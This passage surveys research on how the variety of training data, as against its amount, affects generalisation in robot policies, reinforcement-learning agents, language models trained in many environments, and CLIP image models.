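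The team used this to plan data collection in 32 rooms, with one object in each room and 50 demonstrations of each object, and tested the plan on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon. In eight unseen rooms with unseen objects, the success rates were 85% for pouring, 92.5% for the mouse task, 87.5% for folding the towel and 90% for unplugging the charger.

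Each of these percentages comes from 40 trials. A robot that succeeds in 36 of 40 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%. Even that range assumes the trials were independent, but they were run in eight rooms, with five trials in each. The pouring policy succeeded every time in four rooms and only twice out of five in another.

The tests were also new only in a limited sense. Each policy learned a single task and would not be able to handle a different one, such as using a farmhouse plate rack. The same red coaster always lay about 10 centimetres to the right of the mug, and the towels were already partly folded and nearly straight on the table. The appearance of the scenes changed a great deal, as did the shapes and sizes of the objects, but the rule linking the robot's observations to the correct actions stayed the same.

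### The same number of demonstrations, spread differently

In the comparison between 1 and 32 settings, more settings also meant more demonstrations. To separate the two effects, the team compared policies trained on similar numbers of demonstrations. The table shows the scores of policies trained on about 450 demonstrations and tested with a new object in a new room.

| Training settings | Demonstrations in each | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
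|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Variety could matter more than the number of demonstrations. A policy trained on all of the roughly 900 demonstrations from eight settings scored 0.63 at pouring and 0.56 with the mouse, well below the policy trained on half as many demonstrations from 32 settings.

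Demonstrations can be spread across too many settings. With about 225 demonstrations in total, the score on the mouse task was 0.82 for 16 settings but 0.70 for 32, where the policy had about seven demonstrations of each. The best pouring score at that total came from eight settings. At about 100 demonstrations, the team found the results too unstable to use.

These comparisons reuse results from the main experiments, with one policy for each combination and 40 trials per policy, so small differences are weak evidence. The pattern was also less consistent when only one thing varied. With a fixed number of demonstrations and the same mouse, the score was 0.60 with 4 rooms, 0.53 with 8, and 0.63 with 16.

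The early plateau probably occurs because all the demonstrations in a room show the same table, lamp and mug. The first few dozen help because they can still show new angles of approach. But for learning what varies between rooms, the sample size is closer to the number of rooms than to the number of demonstrations. This fits Ben-David and colleagues' bound, since more demonstrations from the same rooms can't reduce the distance between source and target, whereas adding a new room changes the source.

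### Kitchens, scenes and demonstrators

Robots can also learn from recordings of people, which are much cheaper to make than recordings of robots. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,362 hours of people doing household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads. For part of the collection, one laboratory controlled who recorded what, using a pool of 16 demonstrators and 16 scenes, and set the number of hours in advance.

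With two hours of recordings from a single scene, dividing the time among more people made the trained network better at predicting a new person's movements. Increasing the number of scenes from 1 to 16 improved its predictions in unseen scenes. Once there was a moderate amount of data, recording for longer in the same scenes added little, while adding scenes still helped. When the researchers fixed the total at four hours and varied the numbers of people and scenes, adding people made less difference as the number of scenes grew.

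These findings agree with the Tsinghua results but are weaker evidence. They compare the average squared error between predicted and actual hand movements, and Punamiya and colleagues acknowledge that no policies were tested on a robot in these comparisons. Lower prediction error may not mean better performance. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports a comparison of training methods in which the policy with the lower error scored 0.72 on the real robot, against 0.90 for the other.

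Researchers can simulate far more settings than they could visit. Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, built 2,500 virtual kitchens by combining 50 floor plans, modelled on homes for sale in the United States, with 50 styles of appliances, fittings and surfaces. They trained policies for 17 simple tasks, such as opening a drawer, on data from 5, 25 or all 2,500 kitchens. In ten new kitchens, these policies succeeded in 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% of trials respectively. After a little further training in the new kitchens, with 50 demonstrations per task, they succeeded in 53.3%, 56.7% and 62.4%.

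Variety helped here too, but the returns fell off sharply. Going from 25 kitchens to 2,500, more than six doublings, removed about 8% of the remaining failures, while a single doubling in the Tsinghua experiment removed a third or more of the gap. One explanation is that 2,500 combinations of 50 floor plans and 50 styles contain much less variety than 2,500 separately designed kitchens would. Another is that many failures had little to do with unfamiliar surroundings, so training in more kitchens would do little to prevent them. When the researchers trained a similar policy on human demonstrations of 300 tasks, it completed only 43% of the simple tasks in kitchens from its training set.

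### Variety of the kind that the test requires

A new room mostly changes what a robot sees, while a new object may need a different grip. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested the two kinds of change separately in simulated homes. Their robot learned by trial and error, starting from π0.5, a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Each task was to pick up one kind of object in one scene, and the robot practised it for 200 episodes.

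The researchers trained some policies on a box in up to 16 scenes and others on up to eight kinds of object, each in one scene. They then tested all the policies on the box in eight new scenes and on eight new kinds of object. Of the two policies with eight training tasks, the one trained on eight scenes did 6.6 percentage points better than the one trained on eight objects in new scenes, but 9.4 points worse on new objects. Both had practised for the same number of episodes, so the difference came from what varied in training.

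Training on more objects eventually made the robot better than the original π0.5 both on new objects and in new scenes, but training on more scenes hardly helped it with new objects, even with 16 scenes. This may be because training on eight objects in eight scenes also gives the robot some practice with changing surroundings, while moving a box to a new scene barely changes the grip it needs.

Results for individual objects are even more direct evidence that relevance matters. In a larger experiment with up to 144 tasks, one method's success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, mainly when the researchers added training objects shaped a little like bottles, namely soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers. Success with forks and knives improved early, at four tasks, once the training set included spatulas. It levelled off later, and the researchers suspect the objects they added in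 the last step were too unlike cutlery to help.

The training method affected how much the robot gained from variety. One method simply trained the robot to repeat its successful attempts, and even with many tasks this did little for most new objects. Other methods used a critic, a second network that estimates how well an action will turn out. With a critic, the gains over the original model reached 58 points in new scenes and 39 points on new objects. A varied set of tasks therefore isn't enough if the method learns only to repeat what worked on each one. (Developers who train language models by trial and error face a similar choice between more environments and more episodes in each.)

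Demonstrations can also vary in the movement that a given instruction requires. Many robot models take a written instruction along with the camera image. If every demonstration of "put the bowl on the plate" has the bowl in roughly the same place, a policy can learn to make one movement whenever it receives that sentence. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that policies often did this. In 69% of 381 simulated trials with altered scenes or instructions, a version of π0.5 carried out a movement from its training tasks or a mixture of such movements. The movements were smooth, and the robot could even follow an object that had shifted by 10 centimetres, but it had chosen the wrong action.

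More demonstrations of the same kind did not solve this. When the researchers increased the training set from a quarter of the original data to all of it, success in scenes with swapped positions or a changed task stayed at least 34 points below success on familiar tasks. They therefore used new training sets in which the same instruction called for different movements in different scenes, so the instruction alone no longer determined the correct movement.

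On a real robot arm, this raised success with objects in unseen positions from 3 trials out of 40 to 35 out of 40. Each of the main policies learned from 400 demonstrations, so the improvement didn't require a larger set. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference of 32 successes, even with only 40 trials. Some of the gain may come from the training procedure, since the full method also processed each demonstration together with its counterpart from a contrasting scene. Chen and colleagues measured the two effects separately in simulation. The new demonstrations produced most of the gain in scenes with swapped positions, and processing them in pairs added 2 to 5 points in three of the four groups of tasks.

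In an early version of the method, the researchers mirrored each simulated scene from front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the camera image, so the robot had examples of two different movements for the same instruction and almost no way to see which one applied. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, gave the robot the visual cue it needed.

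### When more data or more tasks did not help

These results don't show that adding material to a training set always helps, even when the material is varied. Nasiriany and colleagues compared several mixtures of data for pretraining, the broad first stage of training, before further training on 50 demonstrations of each target task. The average success rate was 21.0% without pretraining, 34.7% after pretraining on human demonstrations of 50 tasks, and 40.0% with 300 tasks. The additional tasks helped most on multi-step jobs that the pretraining didn't include. But each task had 100 demonstrations, so six times as many tasks also meant six times as many demonstrations, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

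Then they added 10,000 computer-generated demonstrations for each of 60 simple tasks, which multiplied the hours of training data by about five. The average fell to 35.9%. On the multi-step jobs that the pretraining didn't include, it fell from 32.3% to 22.7%, slightly lower than with 50 tasks and no generated data. The researchers note that the generated demonstrations varied in quality. They also covered only simple tasks, and may have crowded out the human demonstrations of longer ones.

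Training on a wider range of tasks can also fail to improve performance on new ones. Korniak and colleagues repeated part of their study on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that differ much more from one another in their layouts, movements and goals. Training on as many as 64 of these tasks brought no improvement on the held-out tasks, and the robot that repeated its successful attempts got considerably worse at them. In the picking experiment, by contrast, an unseen object was usually similar to one in the training set, such as a knife when the robot had already trained with a spatula. Sixty-four loosely related tasks may include nothing that close to a held-out task, and the study doesn't show whether a few thousand would.

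Recordings of people guide a robot less directly than recordings of another robot, and their benefit also depended on relevance. Punamiya and colleagues added human recordings to a robot's own demonstrations. Neither eight hours of varied recordings nor recordings of people doing the robot's task in the same kind of scene helped much alone, but combining the two improved performance. Two hours of the closely matched recordings were enough for the robot to start benefiting from the varied ones, and the benefit grew as the researchers increased the varied recordings to eight hours.

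Adding human recordings usually improved performance across three kinds of robot, by as much as 30%. The exception was one robot that got worse at loading a grocery bag. The researchers suspect that its build forced the people steering it to use a different technique from the one in the human recordings. If so, the recordings were good demonstrations of a method this robot couldn't use.

### What pretraining contributes

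The recipe of 32 rooms and 50 demonstrations understates how much experience the robot needed, because the Tsinghua policies used an image network, DINOv2, that had already learned from a very large collection of photographs. When the team trained the same network from scratch on pouring demonstrations from 32 settings, it scored 0.03, compared with 0.90 for the pretrained version. The pretrained network scored 0.00 when it was not adjusted to the task. Presumably the photographs taught the network to pick out objects and their edges under all kinds of lighting, and the demonstrations taught it how to handle a bottle. The policy needed both, even though the photographs contained no robot movements.

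Pretraining on robot data can reduce the number of demonstrations a new task requires. In Nasiriany and colleagues' virtual kitchens, pretrained policies needed about a third as many demonstrations of the target tasks to roughly match the success rates of policies without pretraining. But without any demonstrations from the target kitchens, the pretrained policy completed almost none of the multi-step jobs there, including jobs it had been trained on in other kitchens.

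Pretraining on robot data does not always help either. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with the same design, both trained on general images and text. One of them, π0, had also learned from a large collection of robot data. The researchers trained both models on the same new simulated tasks, then tested them on familiar tasks and several kinds of unfamiliar ones. With a single robot arm, π0 averaged 31.7% and the other model 22.8%. With two arms, π0 averaged 29.6% and the other model 30.4%, even though π0's earlier data included similar two-armed robots. π0's single-arm advantage was also small in the most unfamiliar tests, which used kinds of object absent from the new training tasks. There, π0 scored 11.6% and the other model 7.7%.

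In one test on the same benchmark, much broader experience helped in those cases. Wilcox and colleagues connected a general language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to the two simulated arms through a set of movement commands, without training it on any of the benchmark's demonstrations. On familiar two-armed tasks it succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the best specialised model, π0.5. On new kinds of object it succeeded 52.4% of the time, twice as often as the best specialised model. The comparison is rough, because the language model had only 10 trials per task and the others had 50. The language model succeeded only 26.5% of the time at passing objects from one hand to the other, a skill where knowing an unfamiliar object's name helps little.

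## More episodes of the same task compared with more kinds of task

Demonstrations take up people's time, so robot researchers have to ration them. But once somebody has written a simulated environment, an agent can run as many episodes in it as computing time allows. Researchers using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, can therefore give an agent practically unlimited experience and find out what repetition achieves without variety.

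### How an agent learns from its own attempts

After a batch of episodes, the training program makes actions that led to better-than-usual rewards more likely, and other actions less likely. With language models, a common way to define "usual" is to have the model attempt the same problem several times. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, used a version of this method in which the change depends on each attempt's advantage:

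advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets a problem right in two of eight attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so the two correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the six wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the parameters.

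Under this method, repeated episodes of a problem are useful only while some go better than others, so the model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves.

### Generated game levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) measured the effect of repetition in a video game several years before anyone did so with language models. The paper introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin at the far right, past obstacles and moving enemies. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically endless. The researchers trained nine agents for the same number of time steps. Eight each trained on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all.

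Agents trained on few levels mastered them but did much worse on levels they had never played. The gap was substantial for agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels did best on new ones. If all the agents played a similar number of episodes, the one with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times and could do well by memorising what to do at each spot.

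Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with the 16 Procgen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, once the set was large enough, adding more levels improved the agents' scores on the training levels, even though they played each level less often. This supports the argument that varied experience leads a system to learn general rules.

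### Two rules that fit every episode

Closing the gap shows that an agent can handle new levels of the kind the generator makes. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end in both training and test levels. An agent can therefore score perfectly either by learning to get the coin or by learning to go right and ignoring the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to a random position to see which rule the agents had learned. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles skilfully. This kind of failure, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

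More episodes of the usual kind could not have prevented this. Someone who wanted to judge between the two rules from the agent's rewards could use Bayes' rule:

odds after n episodes = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here the odds are those of "get the coin" against "go right", and each r is the probability of that episode's reward under the first rule divided by its probability under the second. When the coin is at the end, both rules lead to the same reward, so r is 1 and even a million such episodes leave the odds unchanged. As in the puzzle of green and grue emeralds, the training data fit both rules equally well, because an agent that goes right gets as much reward as one that pursues the coin. Which rule the agent learns then depends on something other than the rewards, such as which one is easier for the network to represent.

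Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Moving the coin in a few per cent of levels made the failure much rarer, and moving it in more levels made the failure rarer still. If the coin is moved in 3% of levels, an agent that always goes right loses at most 3% of the available reward. That small loss was enough to change what agents learned, because those levels were the only ones where going right and going to the coin led to different results.

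"Go right" is a shortcut, as texture was for the roadside detector, and medical image classifiers learn shortcuts too. A shortcut can be a sensible rule in training. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

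### From one environment to 256

Two levels of CoinRun differ in layout but have the same goal and controls. Environments for language models can differ much more, since one might be about sorting numbers and another about Sudoku. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such environments by hand for *RLVE*. Each is a program that can generate unlimited problems and check the answers. One program generates a mathematical function, differentiates it, and gives the model only the derivative, from which the model has to recover the original function. The program can easily check the answer without solving that harder problem itself.

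The researchers held out 50 randomly chosen environments from training and took 50 problems from each to make a test of 2,500 problems. From the remaining environments, they formed sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones. They used the same procedure to train four language models on each set, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

All four models were more accurate on the held-out environments when they had trained on more environments. Even the single environment could generate unlimited new problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain the difference. This extends the CoinRun finding that new levels helped where replaying old ones did not, because here even new problems helped only when they were of a new kind.

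But the experiment can't fully separate general skill from coverage. The held-out environments came from the same collection as the training ones, which contains families of related problems. For example, half of the first ten environments in its alphabetical list are counting problems. A random set of 256 is much more likely than a set of four to include a close relative of any given test environment. The experiment also used only one series of nested sets, so the results for the smallest sets depend on which environments happened to be in them.

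Zeng and colleagues then trained a model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, on all 400 environments and tested it on six outside benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and logical reasoning. The model had already been trained on about 136,000 problems for over 20,000 hours of H100 processor time, and had stopped improving much. Training it for a further 1,100 hours on the 400 environments raised its average score by 3.37 points, while continuing on the original problems for 3,600 hours raised it by only 0.49 points.

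The benchmarks came from a different collection than the environments, so close similarity between training and test tasks is a less likely explanation for this gain. However, the two kinds of training differed in more than the number of environments. The original problems already covered mathematics, programming, logic, science and following instructions, and the model had trained on them before. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model. Each started with its easiest problems and added a harder level whenever the model got at least 90% right at the current top level. Once there were more than four levels, it dropped the easiest.

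To test the effect of adjusting difficulty separately, the researchers trained the larger model on a single environment, either sorting or multiplication, with fixed or adjustable difficulty. With a low fixed limit, the model eventually solved everything, so all its attempts at each problem earned the same reward and learning stopped. With a high fixed limit, most problems were too easy or too hard to be useful. Adjustable difficulty gave better results on the 50 held-out environments, even though the model still practised only one kind of problem. It also did better than a fixed range when the researchers trained all four models on the same 256 environments. Well-chosen difficulty therefore probably accounts for some of the advantage of 3.37 points over 0.49, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

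The same uncertainty affects a comparison with DeepMath-103K, a fixed collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. Another model of the same size averaged about 2 points higher after training on the 400 environments than after training on DeepMath-103K for the same number of steps. Training on the environments also led to higher scores on most of the mathematics benchmarks, even though DeepMath-103K consists entirely of mathematics.

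### The same number of problems, divided among more kinds

The clearest test of variety keeps the number of problems the same. Sancaktar and colleagues did this with four kinds of generated programming exercise. In the first, the model writes a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. In the others, it works out what a program will output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a program fail a test. One model trained on 20,000 problems of the first kind, and another trained on 5,000 of each kind.

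The mixed set produced better scores on two mathematics benchmarks, although none of the training problems were mathematics questions. This may be because tracing a program by hand requires careful step-by-step calculation. On a programming benchmark, the kind of task the uniform set gave the most practice in, the model trained on the mixed set was slightly less likely to be right on its first attempt but more likely to be right at least once in ten attempts.

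Adding more programming contest problems achieved little. Scores levelled off early whether the model trained on 25,000 or 81,000 of them. When the researchers instead added 20,000 generated problems to the 25,000 and kept the amount of training the same, the model did better on most programming measures than with the 81,000. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same or fell slightly, though two other models improved in both subjects.

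The difficulty of the problems also mattered. Sancaktar and colleagues trained models on 3,036 easy, medium or hard problems. Training on easy problems brought quick gains, but mainly on other easy problems, while training on hard ones led to slow progress because the model rarely solved any. Medium problems gave the best balance. A larger collection can therefore help less than expected if its extra problems are too easy or too hard, even when their subject matter is relevant.

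### Counting environments

Studies of two other kinds of task suggest that the number of environments in a training set is at best a rough measure of how useful the set will be, even if variety helps.

In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use software tools, such as those for booking travel or managing files. They built 85 simulated services with 842 tools, then compared training on 50, 75 and all 85 services. With each increase, models of three sizes scored higher on a separate test of multi-step tool use. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the researchers suggest may be because the later services overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 services and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even without overlap. The smaller sets presumably also contained fewer training tasks, in which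 case the comparison mixes the effects of variety and amount.

They also compared their models with models that other teams had trained from the same starting point. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks for the largest size, 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Environments | Training tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | – | – | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |
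| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |

The training set with the most environments gave the lowest score, slightly below that of the model before training, and the set with the fewest gave the highest. The number of environments alone is therefore a poor predictor of the score. These results don't show that fewer environments are better, because the teams trained their models in different ways. Xu and colleagues credit their result partly to thorough checks that the tools worked and to realistic training requests that left some details unstated.

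Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, conclude that the diversity of tasks matters more for generalisation than the quantity of data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, and tested it on five benchmarks of logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Training on ten tasks led to a better average score than training on three, even though each of the ten had less than a third as much data.

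The averages were 50.4 before training, 53.0 after training on three tasks, 52.9 on five, 53.1 on seven and 53.6 on all ten. Three tasks account for most of the improvement, and the other seven add 0.6 points. Differences this small could easily be luck, because one of the five benchmarks has only 198 questions, and answering three more of them correctly raises the overall average by 0.3 points.

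Another result from Li and colleagues weakens their claim. In six runs, they trained the model only on the route problem, varying the mix of easy and hard examples and their order. The averages on the same five benchmarks ranged from 51.5 to 52.9. The best of these single-task runs did as well as the run with five tasks, and varying difficulty and order made more difference than going from three tasks to ten. Most of the benefit may come from general practice at working through a problem and presenting the answer in the required format, and one task might provide nearly enough of that practice. The largest gain was on the benchmark for following instructions, which fits that explanation.

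The findings of Li and colleagues are compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues, because going from three tasks to ten is a much smaller change than going from one to 256, and general benchmarks are less like the training tasks than held-out puzzles from the same collection are. All of these studies used fairly small models. Larger models have already learned from more varied text and may gain either more or less from each new environment.

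### When the new environment is very different

Environments can also differ in what the agent sees and what it is allowed to do. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each language model in one of five text-based environments and tested it in all five. In WebShop, the agent uses a simulated online shop; in SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine; in TextCraft, it crafts Minecraft items; in ALFWorld, it does household tasks; and in BabyAI, it moves around a grid. The table shows the larger (7-billion-parameter) model's average scores over eight attempts at each task.

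| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised the model's scores there by about 41 points on average, but by only 3.4 points in the other four. Within one environment, experience carried over very well. When the researchers trained the model only on WebShop tasks it had found easy, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. More experience in an environment is clearly useful to a developer whose agent will stay there.

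How training in one environment affected scores in another depended on the pair. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. Xi and colleagues explain that both require searching, and that the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points. Relevance can thus be asymmetric in practice, as it is in Hanneke and Kpotufe's theory.

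Training in one environment made the agent worse in another in five of the 20 pairings. The largest drop was in WebShop, where the agent's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI gives the agent a list of the available actions at every step. According to Xi and colleagues, the agent came to depend on that list and could no longer choose valid actions without one. If so, more episodes in BabyAI would have strengthened that dependence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller model improved in WebShop after the same training, from 15.3 to 28.4.

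Training in an additional environment didn't reliably improve scores in unfamiliar ones. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but after further training in BabyAI it scored 23.0. Order also mattered, since training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives very little, so starting with BabyAI means going from easy to hard.

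A developer who knows which environments an agent will face can simply train it in all of them. Agents that trained in one environment after another mostly kept what they had learned. A model that scored 86.5 in WebShop still scored 86.3 there after training in TextCraft. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them together, although the agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA, the two environments where training elsewhere helped least.

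### Setting the distance between tasks exactly

Nobody can say exactly how far an online shop is from a grid of rooms. For simple mathematical tasks, researchers can. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied in-context learning, in which a trained model works out a new task from examples in its prompt. Each of their tasks was a rule of the form

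y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

The ten weights, w₁ to w₁₀, define the task. The model saw examples of x and y that followed one rule and had to predict y for a new x. The researchers scaled the weights so that every task was a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. The angle between two points measures how different the tasks are. Tasks 0° apart are identical, and tasks 180° apart have answers with opposite signs for every x.

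The researchers chose one point as the pole and trained 12 models, each only on tasks within a certain angle of it, with limits from 15° to 180°. At 15°, all the training tasks were much alike, while 180° allowed every possible task. Each prompt used a newly drawn task, so the supply of tasks was unlimited in every case. They tested the models on tasks at all distances from the pole.

Models with a limit below about 120° were accurate only on tasks from the range they had trained on. Above about 120°, they were accurate on all tasks, including those on the far side of the sphere, which were not in their training data. When the researchers added random noise to the answers, the threshold moved to about 135°. It stayed near 120° when they changed the number of weights or layers in the network.

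In a further 480 models, the researchers also varied the number of different training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, a model memorised them and failed on new tasks even from the same part of the sphere. With many tasks from a region narrower than the threshold, it could handle new tasks from that region but not from elsewhere. Models did well everywhere only when they trained on many tasks spread over a wide region. The number of tasks a model needed depended on how widely they were spread.

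When the prompt contained only a few examples, models trained on a narrow range of tasks were more accurate on familiar tasks than least squares, the standard general-purpose method. They could make up for the missing information by treating the task as the usual kind, but this caused errors on distant tasks. A perfect statistician who knew the training range would also do badly on those tasks, because the best answer given that knowledge would always be a rule from within the range. The models that succeeded on distant tasks did so because they had not fitted their training distribution perfectly.

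The threshold covers a large share of all possible tasks. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to 90° from any given pole, so a limit of 120° includes about 94% of it. A limit of 90° includes half, and models trained with that limit still failed on distant tasks. In three dimensions, where the threshold was also near 120°, the share is 75%. The models handled tasks from outside their training range only after training on a range that included most of the possible tasks.

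All the tasks also had the same basic form, as CoinRun levels do. Goddard and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which similar models largely failed when the relationship between the examples and the answers changed, even after training on diverse tasks. For more complicated rules, they found the threshold at different angles, from about 60° to 135°. They also note that most real tasks have no obvious way to measure the angle.

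## Retraining models after removing the data most like the test

Researchers can't measure the angle between a photograph of a dog and a sketch of one, but they can change the data a model learns from and see which abilities it loses. Suppose a model recognises sketches although nobody set out to teach it to. Its huge training set may have contained similar sketches. If that explains the ability, a new model trained from scratch without those sketches should lack it. If the new model still recognises sketches, something else in the data must be responsible.

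Several experiments of this kind use CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from captioned images. One network turns each image into an embedding, and another does the same for its caption. Training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with a short caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. OpenAI did not publish its training images, so researchers train their own versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web.

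Earlier image classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs lost much of their accuracy on sketches and paintings of the same objects. CLIP attracted attention because it lost far less.

### Removing the closest matches

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanation on six sets of test images with ImageNet's classes. The two most relevant here are ImageNet-Sketch, with about 51,000 sketches, and ImageNet-R, with 30,000 renditions such as paintings and sculptures. The explanation was plausible because the researchers found near-duplicates of 1,553 of the sketches in LAION-400M, but of only 18 in ImageNet's training photographs.

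They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches rose with their similarity to the closest match in LAION, from 35% at a similarity of 0.38 to as much as 69% for sketches with an almost exact copy.

This correlation doesn't prove that the close matches helped, because an object that people often draw in the same way may be both common on the web and easy to recognise. So the researchers took a version of LAION with near-repeats removed, about 200 million images, and retrained after removing 50, 100 or 150 million of them. Removing the images most similar to a test lowered accuracy on it much faster than removing the same number at random, while removing the least similar images did little harm. Training on 100 million images chosen for similarity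 to the six tests gave an average accuracy of 50.7%, the same as training on the full 200 million. Training on another set of 100 million, whose makers had picked images only to avoid repetition, gave 43.7%.

Half of the images added nothing measurable on these tests, but they were still relevant to other tasks. On two sets of pictures of digits, the pattern was often reversed, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed the images least like ImageNet's.

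Removing 100 million images takes out far more than close matches, so the main experiment was narrower. For each test image, the researchers found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was. They also added ImageNet's training photographs to the LAION images, so that each test image's closest match would be the same as for a model trained on ImageNet alone. The table shows the retrained models' accuracy in per cent.

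| Images removed | Number removed | Photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Close matches to any of the six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing 4% of the images lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points and barely changed accuracy on photographs, so the close matches did contribute, but the model kept most of its ability. Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on sketches rises predictably with accuracy on photographs, and that trend predicts about 14% on sketches for a model with 68.3% on photographs. The retrained CLIP got 44.8%, although its training set contained no closer match to any sketch than ImageNet does. This is strong evidence against the simplest version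 of the similarity explanation, that a model succeeds only when its training data included nearly the same picture.

The experiment equalised the similarity of the closest match to each test image, but not the number of fairly close matches. After the removal, the LAION training set still had about 8.9 million images within 10% of the similarity limit for sketches, nearly 70 times as many as ImageNet's 131,000. The experiment also measured similarity with a CLIP model, and another network might have given some pairs different scores. A much larger CLIP model ranked the closest matches similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six tests, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that they removed every close match.

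They also point out that when the test image was a sketch of a dog, their procedure removed sketches of dogs but left many sketches of other things. This is like removing every kitchen demonstration that uses the same plate as the test, but keeping demonstrations of other plates going into the same kind of rack.

### Removing a whole style

Several of the same researchers had to remove sketches in general to find out whether the remaining sketches were responsible. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted images by domain, meaning broad visual style. They counted images with fine, realistic texture as natural, and sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They classed images with elements of both, or of neither, as ambiguous.

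One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, and the team used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of LAION by style. The team set the confidence threshold so that about 98% of the images the classifiers accepted would be sorted correctly. This left most of LAION unsorted but produced two fairly pure collections, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The team also ran the classifiers on the test sets and found some images of the wrong style.

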